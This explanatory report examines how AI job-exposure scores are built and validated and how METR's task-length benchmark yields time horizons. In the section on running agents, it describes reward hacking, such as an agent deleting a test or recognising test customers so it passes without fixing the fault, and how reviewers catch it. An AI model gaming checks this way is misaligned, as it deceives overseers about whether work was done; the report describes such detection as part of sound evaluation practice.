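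A correlation of 0.81 with the mean of the four people's ratings is close to the maximum possible. Because the people disagree, their mean is noisy, with a reliability of 0.79, so even a perfect score would correlate with it at only about √0.79 = 0.89. Gan also left out each person in turn and compared how well that person and the model predicted the average of the remaining three. The model predicted it better all four times, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the omitted person.

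This makes the model a better guide to what people think on average than one more person would be, but it doesn't make the model right. Gan writes that reasonable readers differ over these statements and that no outside standard could settle who is correct. In an earlier check, two model coders scored 500 statements, and their scores correlated at 0.991. Gan counts this as evidence that the scores are reproducible, not as human validation.

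The 0.81 does not apply to exposure. Whether a worker produces or judges is often clear from the verb in the task statement, but exposure depends on how long the task takes, which part takes longest and how much checking AI output needs, none of which are in the statement. Gan also had a model score whether current AI can do each task to a professional standard, which is closer to exposure, but the four people didn't check those scores.

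His method and his finding about people do apply here. If the four coders' scores vary by similar amounts, a correlation of 0.81 with their mean implies about 0.65 with a single coder, which is not far above the 0.59 between GPT-4 and Eloundou and colleagues' human labels. The scales and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the disagreement over exposure is ordinary variation between human raters, which researchers could reduce by having several people rate each task.

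### Giving the rater something to read

Mouchel and his co-authors think the main problem is the model's prior. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, a May 2026 position paper, they argue that exposure scores used for policy should rest on outside evidence, that readers should be able to inspect the reasoning behind them, and that researchers should revalidate them regularly.

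To show that this is feasible, they built a system that looks up evidence before each rating. For each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs, a program turns the job description and task statement into a search query, searches about 35,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts, and keeps up to six relevant passages. The rater model reads these passages along with O\*NET survey data on the job, such as how often it involves talking face to face. The model then splits the task into parts, assigns a label and gives a short rationale that cites its sources. The researchers used three models with published weights so that others can rerun the ratings.

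The labels became much more stable with the evidence. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without the evidence and less than 1.6% with it. This makes the labels more reproducible, but a longer and more specific prompt can also make a model repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

To test whether the new labels were better, the researchers showed five people both labels for 200 cases in which the evidence had changed the label, in random order and without the rationales. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%. This is weak support because the five were authors and members of the research group, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.36, and they chose between two labels from models instead of assigning their own. The same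 researchers do not count such preference comparisons as evidence in their November index, where they report that the added context mainly changes the level of the scores and not the ranking.

Only about 60% of occupations had a relevant passage in the evidence for at least one of their tasks, and coverage was poorest in production and construction. For the other 40% or so, the rater relied on its prior, the survey data and the instructions. Yahoo and Forbes supplied more than half of the news articles. Journalists write more about AI in offices than on building sites, and some of their articles repeat companies' claims.

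The proposal's main strength is that readers can inspect the ratings. A paralegal who disagrees with a label can read the passages behind it and point out, for example, that the software they describe handles only simple leases. She couldn't do this with GPT-4's 2023 labels. Mouchel and his co-authors argue that a closed model's reasoning shouldn't be the basis for public policy because nobody can audit it. One objection is that this excludes most of the most capable models, and small open models may underestimate what larger systems can do.

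### Old scores in new studies

Lund and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Cohere, traced a sample of later studies that rely on the 2023 scores and found that these studies often omit the original warnings. One 2026 study of career paths doesn't cite the scores but takes its figures from two publications that used them. Its readers would have to trace the figures back through those publications to find the warning that the task list might misrepresent how people work.

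Eloundou and colleagues rated how exposed American tasks were to the AI of early 2023. Researchers who used the scores in Denmark had to match American occupations to an international classification, and could study only those that matched cleanly. A British study had to assume that jobs with similar titles involve similar work. O\*NET has had twelve updates since 2023, which added, removed and re-rated tasks. It has no separate category for the data workers who label examples for training AI, many of them outside the United States.

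Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models have improved by 26% since the scores came out, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the index has no natural zero and a 26% rise doesn't mean that 26% of the labels are out of date. Still, current systems can clearly do much more than the chatbot in the original rubric.

Running the old rubric again with a new model wouldn't solve this. According to Northwestern University's account, Yin and her co-authors warn that it would introduce a systematic bias relative to the original scores. As with the court reporters, a score could change because AI capabilities changed or because the rater did. To tell which, researchers would need both the old and new models to rate the same tasks under the same rubric, which is possible only while the old model is still available.

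### Errors that raters share

The disagreement that Yin and colleagues found is evidence against the scores, because when raters disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence for the scores, because raters can all make the same mistake.

Suppose that AI could halve the time for 30% of a lawyer's tasks, and that seven models estimate this share. All seven learned from articles that praised AI's legal drafting and rarely mentioned the hours lawyers spend checking it. This shared error adds 0.20 to every estimate. Each model also makes a small error of its own, and the seven scores are 0.56, 0.46, 0.52, 0.45, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.49. They average 0.50 and lie close together, so a researcher might report the result with confidence. Averaging has removed the individual errors but not the shared one. Seven unbiased models would have produced the same scores if the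 true share were 0.50, so the researcher cannot detect the shared error from the scores alone.

Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, make the general point that if every source distorts the true exposure in the same way, the scores look the same as accurate scores of different true exposures. Statistical methods for combining several raters therefore have to assume that the raters' errors are unrelated, or at least uncorrelated, and more data of the same kind can't test that assumption.

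A simple formula shows how quickly the value of extra raters disappears. If n raters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two raters' errors is r, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent raters. Seven models with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 7 / 4 = 1.75 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2. Even a thousand models could not be worth more than two in the first case or 1.25 in the second.

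Nobody knows r for exposure ratings, because calculating it would require the true exposures. There is reason to expect it to be high, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some models come from the same family. Three of the seven models in the November index are Qwen models. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), which uses models to score a different property of tasks, two Claude models correlated 0.77 with each other but only 0.41 and 0.31 with a GPT model. The paper concludes that models from the same family are preferable for a correction method that uses one rater's scores to cancel another's errors. That seems backwards, because the method needs raters whose errors are unrelated, and the similarity of models within a family is a reason to doubt that theirs are.

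High reliability figures for groups of models have the same weakness, because they count whatever the models have in common as signal, including any mistake they all make. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, used fourteen models to score work on several dimensions and reported reliability between 0.95 and 0.99 for their consensus. On the dimension where the models agreed least, a single model's reliability was only 0.57. Under the standard formula, averaging fourteen raters is enough to raise 0.57 to 0.95.

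Human raters are a useful check on model raters only if their errors have different causes. People who know a job just from a one-line statement, and know AI from the same news coverage the models were trained on, may make the same mistakes as the models. A lawyer who has spent a month checking AI drafts knows something that isn't in the statement. Mouchel and colleagues, whose November index has no outside human validation, propose asking people with experience in each occupation to label a random sample of the disputed tasks.

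## Checking exposure scores against time savings, usage and employment

Researchers can test an exposure label by timing workers. If a task is E1, workers with a language model should finish it in half the time or less, with results that are just as good. Researchers can randomly assign workers to do the task with or without AI, time them, and have graders judge the results without knowing who had help. Random assignment is necessary because workers who decide for themselves tend to use AI on the tasks where it helps most.

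### Timed trials

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran a trial of this kind, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 453 professionals to write short documents of the sort their jobs require, and gave half of them ChatGPT. The people with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The time saving is large but less than half, so a rater who went by this average would have to give the writing the label E0, which bricklaying also gets.

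Time savings were smaller in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, which means they spent about 13% less time on each issue.

Checking AI output can use up much of the time it saves when people have a reason to care about the result. In the two writing experiments of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), with about 200 and 400 participants, some people had an AI assistant, and everyone could earn a reward for either originality or technical quality. Those with the assistant spent only slightly less time writing. The paper suggests that the rewards discouraged people from accepting the model's text unchanged, and that reading, judging and revising it took effort. The rubric's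 equal-quality condition requires the same care, so these experiments may be a fairer test of that condition than a trial in which nothing depends on the result.

Whether AI saves time in programming depends heavily on the details of the task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took 56% less time, which passes the rubric's test. In 2025 METR got the opposite result from 16 experienced developers who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

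A one-line task statement about writing code covers both building a new web server and repairing a large project that the developer knows well, so any single exposure label a rater picks will be wrong for one of them.

METR's result is compatible with an E1 label for the average programmer, because the rubric describes a worker of average expertise and these developers knew their code so well that a model had less to add. The trial does cast doubt on raters' judgement, though. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. Someone who rates a task from a one-line description can make the same mistake.

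### Why the trials became harder to run

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the result in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

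The trial ran into difficulty because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Such tasks are among the strongest candidates for an E1 label, so the trial was losing the cases in which the rubric's claim is most likely to be true. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken them.

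For these reasons, METR thinks that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

The developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before learning which condition they would get. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimated a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The forecasts therefore picked out tasks with a larger estimated gain, but even that gain was far short of halving the time. The developers also knew the project and had written the task descriptions themselves, which none of the raters behind the exposure indices had done.

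Studies can avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR assigned some of them Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures progress from one model to the other and can't show whether either model halves the time an unaided person needs.

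Trials also cover only a few kinds of work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) sets up a randomised trial for designers. It notes that designers often say they adopt AI to save time, but that few studies have measured the savings on everyday design tasks. Most of O\*NET's 19,265 task statements describe work that no such trial has timed, and none of the trials above drew its tasks at random from that list.

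### Asking workers how much time they save

Surveys reach many more occupations, and workers mostly report small savings. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that users of generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working hours in the previous week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found an average time reduction of 1.9% across 156 tasks. The largest reduction was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer, mostly ones that involved physical coordination or handling complaints.

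These figures reflect how people use AI now, including people who use it badly or for only a small part of the task, whereas scores under the rubric estimate what AI could do for someone with the right tool. Information work still ranks above physical and face-to-face work, as the exposure scores predict.

Other surveys give much higher figures. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent put the change in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. Part of the gap comes from differences in what respondents were asked. METR distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of what they produce. For example, an analyst who used to write one report a week might now write it in four-fifths of the time and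 spend the rest of the week on charts she would never have made by hand. Her speed-up is modest on the report and very large on the charts, and the value of her work rises by a different amount. An exposure index can predict only the speed-up on her old tasks, because its task list describes the job as it was.

### Records of what people use AI for

Companies that run chatbots can see which tasks people bring to them. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a measure of "observed exposure" by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They match anonymized conversations, and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, with O\*NET's task statements. Each task then gets a score called penetration, which Mouchel and colleagues write as three factors multiplied together:

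penetration = enough use (0 or 1) × rated feasible (0 or 1) × automation factor (0.5 to 1)

The first factor is 1 if Anthropic recorded at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task. The second is 1 if GPT-4 labelled the task E1 or E2 in 2023. The third gives full weight to work people hand over to Claude completely and half weight to work they do with it. A task with 400 uses, all of them collaborative, scores 0.5 if GPT-4 labelled it E1 or E2 and 0 if GPT-4 labelled it E0.

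An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time spent on each task. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. Yu dates the traffic behind this release to August and November 2025.

Anthropic also reports the distribution of Claude usage before it applied the second factor, and this distribution supports the 2023 labels. Tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E1, meaning that a language model could speed them up, were about 14% of all tasks but accounted for 68% of usage. Only 3% of usage was for E0 tasks, which were about 45% of all tasks.

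In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft similarly matched conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to O\*NET's work activities. They separated the activity the user wanted help with from the activity the AI performed. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user is repairing equipment and the chatbot is giving technical advice, so a measure that ignored the difference could wrongly count the repair as the AI's work.

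The main weakness of all such records is that a chat rarely reveals the user's job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared the records of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with a survey in which workers said which of their own tasks they used AI for. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O\*NET task lists include it. A lawyer who polishes a contract and a scientist who polishes a paper are both editing, but O\*NET lists the lawyer's work under drafting legal documents and the scientist's under writing up research. The software that sorts the chats lacks this information about the user's job, so it puts them into a few general categories. Those categories are mostly about handling text, and raters readily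 label such tasks E1, so Anthropic's 68% may be too high.

### What workers report, and what no use means

Bick and colleagues used a survey in which workers give their occupation, see the ten most important work activities that O\*NET lists for it, and say which ones they do and which they use AI for. This avoids the sorting problem and includes people who never use a chatbot. Across four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they found that exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the index, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Use is higher than predicted in jobs where people decide for themselves how to work.

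Another analysis found a weaker relationship in earlier data from the same survey. Ogut and Yin merged five exposure measures, including GPT-4's 2023 ratings, into a composite and compared it with the share of workers in each occupation who reported using AI at work in 2024. Across 333 occupations, the rank correlation was 0.28, where 0 means the two orderings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. An index that explains 53% of the variation would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.73. Small samples may account for some of the difference, since one year of the survey has few respondents per occupation and random error in the adoption rates pulls the correlation towards zero. The 0.28 figure is also for the composite, so it doesn't measure how well the 2023 scores alone track AI use.

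A low correlation with usage wouldn't prove the scores wrong, because a task can lack recorded use even if AI is able to do it. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, which GPT-4 rated fully exposed. Anthropic has not seen Claude do this, but agrees that a language model could speed it up. The law, the pharmacy's software, or a rule that a person must verify every prescription may prevent it. Pharmacists might also use another company's product, or use Claude too rarely for the task to reach 100 records.

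Workers who do the same task also differ in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of the people who do it use AI, and in most tasks fewer than half do. If AI helps one accountant with reconciliations and her colleague has never tried it, his not using it isn't evidence that AI can't help with the task. Use is also still spreading. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the share of workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026.

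Recorded use of AI for a task doesn't mean it saved much time. A nurse who has Claude tidy the wording of her notes adds to the usage count for patient documentation even if this saves her only one minute out of twenty.

### Testing the 2023 scores against Claude usage

The November 2026 study by Mouchel and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to check exposure scores against usage. Seven open models rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in a recent version of O\*NET, once with background material on each task and once without. The researchers made two versions of the index from each set of ratings, for four in total. For one they weighted the seven models equally, and for the other they chose weights that brought the scores closer to Anthropic's penetration measure.

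They then tested how well each version, and GPT-4's 2023 scores, separated tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it. The test used 3,391 tasks that had played no part in choosing the weights, 257 of which had recorded use. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded use has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

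| Tasks compared | GPT-4's 2023 scores | The four new versions |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,391 tasks | 0.766 | 0.791 to 0.821 |
| The same, with new scores rounded to three levels | 0.766 | 0.748 to 0.788 |
| Only the 1,863 tasks that GPT-4 had rated feasible | 0.543 | 0.642 to 0.670 |
| The same, with new scores rounded to three levels | 0.543 | 0.598 to 0.639 |

The 2023 scores appear to do fairly well in the first row, but the test is partly circular. Penetration can be above zero only if GPT-4 rated the task feasible, so GPT-4's scores helped define the outcome they are supposed to predict. Even if people use Claude every day for a task that GPT-4 labelled E0, the task's penetration is zero and the label counts as a correct prediction.

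The published counts show how much this helps. GPT-4 had rated 1,528 of the 3,391 tasks E0, and the filter marks all of them as unused. They make up 48.8% of the 3,134 unused tasks. Whenever the random unused task is one of these, the 2023 score wins automatically. Suppose that GPT-4's labels were worthless for all the other tasks, so that the score won only half of the remaining comparisons. Its AUC would still be

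0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.5 = 0.744

The actual figure, 0.766, is barely higher. Nearly all of the apparent success would have appeared even if the difference between E1 and E2 meant nothing.

The third row removes this advantage by comparing only tasks that GPT-4 had rated feasible. The 2023 scores for these tasks have just two values, so an AUC of 0.543 means that the E1 label was only about nine percentage points more common among used tasks than among unused ones. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that E1 tasks account for 68% of all usage, because a few E1 tasks can have a very large number of chats, while the AUC counts each task once, however often it was used.

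E0 tasks had only 3% of the usage before Anthropic applied the filter, so the filter may have removed little. If that 3% was concentrated in a handful of tasks, GPT-4 would have nearly the same AUC in an unfiltered test. The AUC would be much lower if the 3% was spread over hundreds of tasks with just over 100 uses each. Publishing the unfiltered measure would show how much the filter changed the AUC.

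The new index does better among the feasible tasks, and fitting to Claude usage doesn't explain this, since the two versions with equal weights were built without the usage data and scored 0.653 and 0.642. Part of the lead on all tasks comes from finer scores, because an average of seven ratings produces fewer ties than GPT-4's three levels. That lead disappears when the new scores are rounded. The lead among feasible tasks remains after rounding, but its meaning is less certain. The seven models were trained on text written after millions of people had started using chatbots, so their ratings may reflect which tasks people bring to a chatbot rather than how much time anyone saves.

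People can also use AI for a task without halving the time it takes. The version with background material and fitted weights rates 304 of 1,288 tasks with recorded use as E0. Mouchel and colleagues explain that most of these tasks involve some drafting or documentation, but the slowest part of the work is something else. In such cases the E0 rating may well be right, even though the test counts it as an error.

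The researchers also ran a test without any Anthropic data. Tomlinson and colleagues had classified O\*NET tasks as physical or not, and the new versions separated the two groups with AUCs from 0.866 to 0.915, compared with 0.815 for the 2023 scores. This test can catch blunders, but almost any index will score well on a test that includes physical work. Ogut and Yin summarized 232 O\*NET attributes of each occupation in a single number, which runs from dexterity and strength at one end to reading and computer use at the other. The number contains no information about AI, yet its rank correlation with their composite exposure score was 0.87.

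### How the integration credit changes the count

The headline numbers depend most on δ, the credit that an E2 task receives. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5 at each of five values of δ. The table gives these counts in millions. Both versions of the new index in the table include the background material.

| δ | GPT-4's 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to usage |
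|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same 2023 labels, the number of exposed workers rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million as δ increases, or from about 4% of the workforce to about 57%. The earlier example of an occupation with ten tasks, two of them E1 and five E2, shows why. Its score is 0.20 + 0.50 × δ, so it counts as exposed once δ passes 0.6, even though the work and the technology haven't changed.

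The 2023 scores are so sensitive to δ because GPT-4 gave the labels for added software and images to 41.4% of tasks. The new models, when they had the background material, gave them to between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven new models also used E1 more often than GPT-4 had. As a result, both versions of the new index count more workers as exposed than the 2023 scores do when δ is 0, and fewer when δ is 1.

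Choosing the δ whose scores best match actual usage would measure what Claude's users did in late 2025 rather than what AI could do. The target, Anthropic's occupation scores, also has GPT-4's labels built into it. For the 2023 scores, the best match is at the familiar δ of one half, where the correlation with Anthropic's scores peaks at 0.64. For the new index fitted to usage, the best match is at a δ of 0.25.

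Fitting an index to one company's usage also skews it towards the jobs of that company's users. Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers, so the fitting favours models that give other occupations low scores. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 0.5% under the fitted index. A retraining programme that relied on the fitted index would pass over nearly all of these workers, partly because people in their jobs don't use Claude.

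### Employment

Some economists test exposure scores by checking whether employment fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Faster work can lead a firm to employ fewer people or more, so even perfect exposure scores may not predict whether employment rises or falls.

Pre-existing trends are the bigger practical obstacle. The usual method compares changes in exposed and unexposed occupations, which works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Ogut and Yin checked this with 8.9 million records of American workers from 2015 to 2024 and found that they had not. Exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online during the pandemic, so a later return to normal looks like job losses from AI. Over the whole period, higher composite exposure scores are associated with a fall in employment after 2022. When Ogut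 and Yin leave out the two pandemic years, the estimate becomes slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect also varied by a factor of eleven across six exposure measures, and it was positive for Webb's patent scores.

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers with the highest observed exposure, although its method would miss an effect much smaller than one percentage point. It also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result is only just statistically significant. Some of those who did not start such jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school. Anthropic also found that the US government's employment projections to 2034 are slightly lower for occupations with more observed exposure, but are not related in this way to the 2023 scores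 alone. This agreement is weak support for Anthropic's measure because the projections are themselves forecasts.

### A validation procedure

Each of these checks has a weakness that another could offset. Trials measure time savings but cover too few tasks, while usage data cover many tasks but don't measure time savings. A researcher could combine the checks as follows to validate an exposure index.

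1. Fix the definition before anyone rates a task. It should name the AI system and its tools, set a standard of quality, count the time spent on checking, and state how much practice the worker has had. Without the last item, a defender of the index can explain away any failed trial by replying that the workers used AI badly.

2. Draw tasks at random from the full list, with enough from each label, and report the plainly physical ones separately. The sample must include E0 tasks, because a study that tries AI only where raters expect it to help will never find the tasks they wrongly ruled out.

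3. Have several people who do each job rate its tasks without seeing the published label or each other's answers. They should estimate the minutes for each part of the task with and without AI instead of choosing a label. Anyone who prefers a threshold of 30% to one of 50% can then apply it to the same answers.

4. Time a subset of the tasks. Workers should commit to a task before learning whether they may use AI, and the researchers should report every task that someone abandons. Graders should not know who had help. It makes sense to test labels in groups, since working times vary too much to settle single tasks cheaply. In METR's second trial, the interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide. That is precise enough to tell a halving from no saving, but not a saving of 45% from one of 55%.

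5. Compare the ratings with usage from several companies and with a survey of workers, using no data that the index under test has already filtered. The comparison should include an AUC for office tasks alone.

6. Report every headline number for δ at 0, one half and 1. Trials of E2 tasks should use a real product, and the index should mark E2 tasks that have no such product as untested.

7. Repeat the rating on fixed dates, with the old and new raters overlapping on a common sample. Some of the timed tasks should also stay the same from one round to the next, so that researchers can trace a change in the scores to the AI, the rater or the work.

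## How a task-length benchmark produces a time horizon

Raters guess how long tasks take, so exposure scores have to be checked against trials, whereas a task-length benchmark starts with trials. The billing software that charges some customers twice can illustrate each step in METR's method.

### Writing a task that a program can mark

METR wants tasks that are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with a success test that a program can run. To turn the billing fault into such a task, an evaluator would copy the company's code, describe the fault, and write tests that pass only if the repaired program charges each customer once and still does everything else it did before. The task has to include everything the solver needs, so if the real developer found the fault by asking a colleague about an earlier change, the evaluator has to put the colleague's answer in the instructions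 or pick a different fault.

The tasks come from the HCAST collection, RE-Bench (which tests machine-learning research), and a set of much shorter software tasks that METR wrote for the purpose.

Benchmark tasks are easy to get wrong. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, which together made up two-fifths of the suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, these tasks generally had a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way to cheat.

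### Timing people

METR then has skilled people do the task as quickly as they can. Suppose four developers who have never seen the billing code attempt the repair. Three succeed in two, four and eight hours, and the fourth gives up. METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other three times, which is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or four hours. The ordinary average would be about 4.7 hours.

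The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the times, converted back to a time. It suits this method because the later steps also put task length on a logarithmic scale, where the step from two hours to four is as big as the step from four to eight. Leaving out the fourth developer probably makes the task look shorter than it is, since she might have needed twelve hours.

Few long tasks have measured human completion times, because paying several experts for days of work is expensive. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26.

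### Running the agent and looking for cheating

METR begins its evaluation of a new model with a small set of practice tasks, which it uses to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The runs could finish in a day, but equipment breaks down and some tasks need repairs, so the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

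Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the success test without doing the task. An agent working on the billing fault might delete the test for double charges, or write code that recognises the made-up customers in the test and charges only them correctly. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Any cheating they miss makes the time horizon too long. Reviewers also check that the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that runs out halfway through a repair may look less capable than it is.

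The software that runs the tests can also affect the result. METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, and the scores of only two, both OpenAI models, differed by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes under Vivaria and 6 minutes under Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 minutes under Inspect. On the revised tasks, METR tested three models under both systems, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between them.

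### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

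success = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × log₂(h / t)))

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, whatever the value of k.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 16-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so log₂(4/16) = −2, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%.

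The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent's odds of success are 4 to 1. The odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, the 50% horizon, and each halving of the task's length multiplies them by exp(0.6), or about 1.82. Reaching 4 to 1 therefore takes ln(4) / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings. Four hours divided by 2 to the power 2.31 gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes.

The gap between the two depends only on the slope. The table compares this agent with another that has the same 50% horizon but twice the slope.

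| Human time for the task | Success rate, k = 0.6 | Success rate, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 8% |
| 64 hours | 8% | 1% |

The two agents would look equal on a chart of 50% horizons, but the second agent's 80% horizon is about an hour and 48 minutes, more than twice the first agent's. A company that wants dependable help with one-hour repairs should prefer the second agent. Someone with a hard 16-hour problem and an easy way to check the answer should prefer the first, because it's almost three times as likely to succeed.

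The evaluator doesn't know h and k in advance, so the fitting program finds the pair of values that makes the observed results most likely. Suppose the agent repairs a two-hour fault in four of six runs and a 16-hour fault in one of six. With k at 0.6, a four-hour horizon gives an expected 3.9 successes on the first task and 1.4 on the second, close to the observed four and one. A one-hour horizon gives only 2.1 and 0.5, so it fits worse. The real fit uses all the tasks in the suite at once and gives some more weight than others.

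Details of the fit can change the estimated time horizon. In early 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Readers often ask for the horizon at 99%, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. For the agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% and a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be 71 seconds. To measure it, METR would need many very short tasks with reliable human times. Even then, a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate, because an agent with a true success rate of 99% has very few real failures. METR instead publishes horizons at 50% and 80%. The two trends are very similar, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in about the same way.

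### Common misreadings

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. METR times people who are new to the code, and an employee who knows it gets more done in eight hours. Most jobs also involve other people and have results that no program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of a few minutes in other work.

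The 50% is also easy to misunderstand, because METR says it describes an agent somewhere between one that succeeds every time on half of all tasks of that length and one that has an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

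GPT-5 had the same result in all six runs on around two-thirds of tasks. If each run were equally likely to succeed or fail, only about 3% of tasks (1 in 32) would produce six successes or six failures.

If an agent had an even chance of success on each attempt, a user who reran it after failures would get at least one success within six attempts 98% of the time. But repeated attempts help GPT-5 only on the third of tasks where its results vary, and a user can't tell from the horizon whether a particular two-hour task is one of them.

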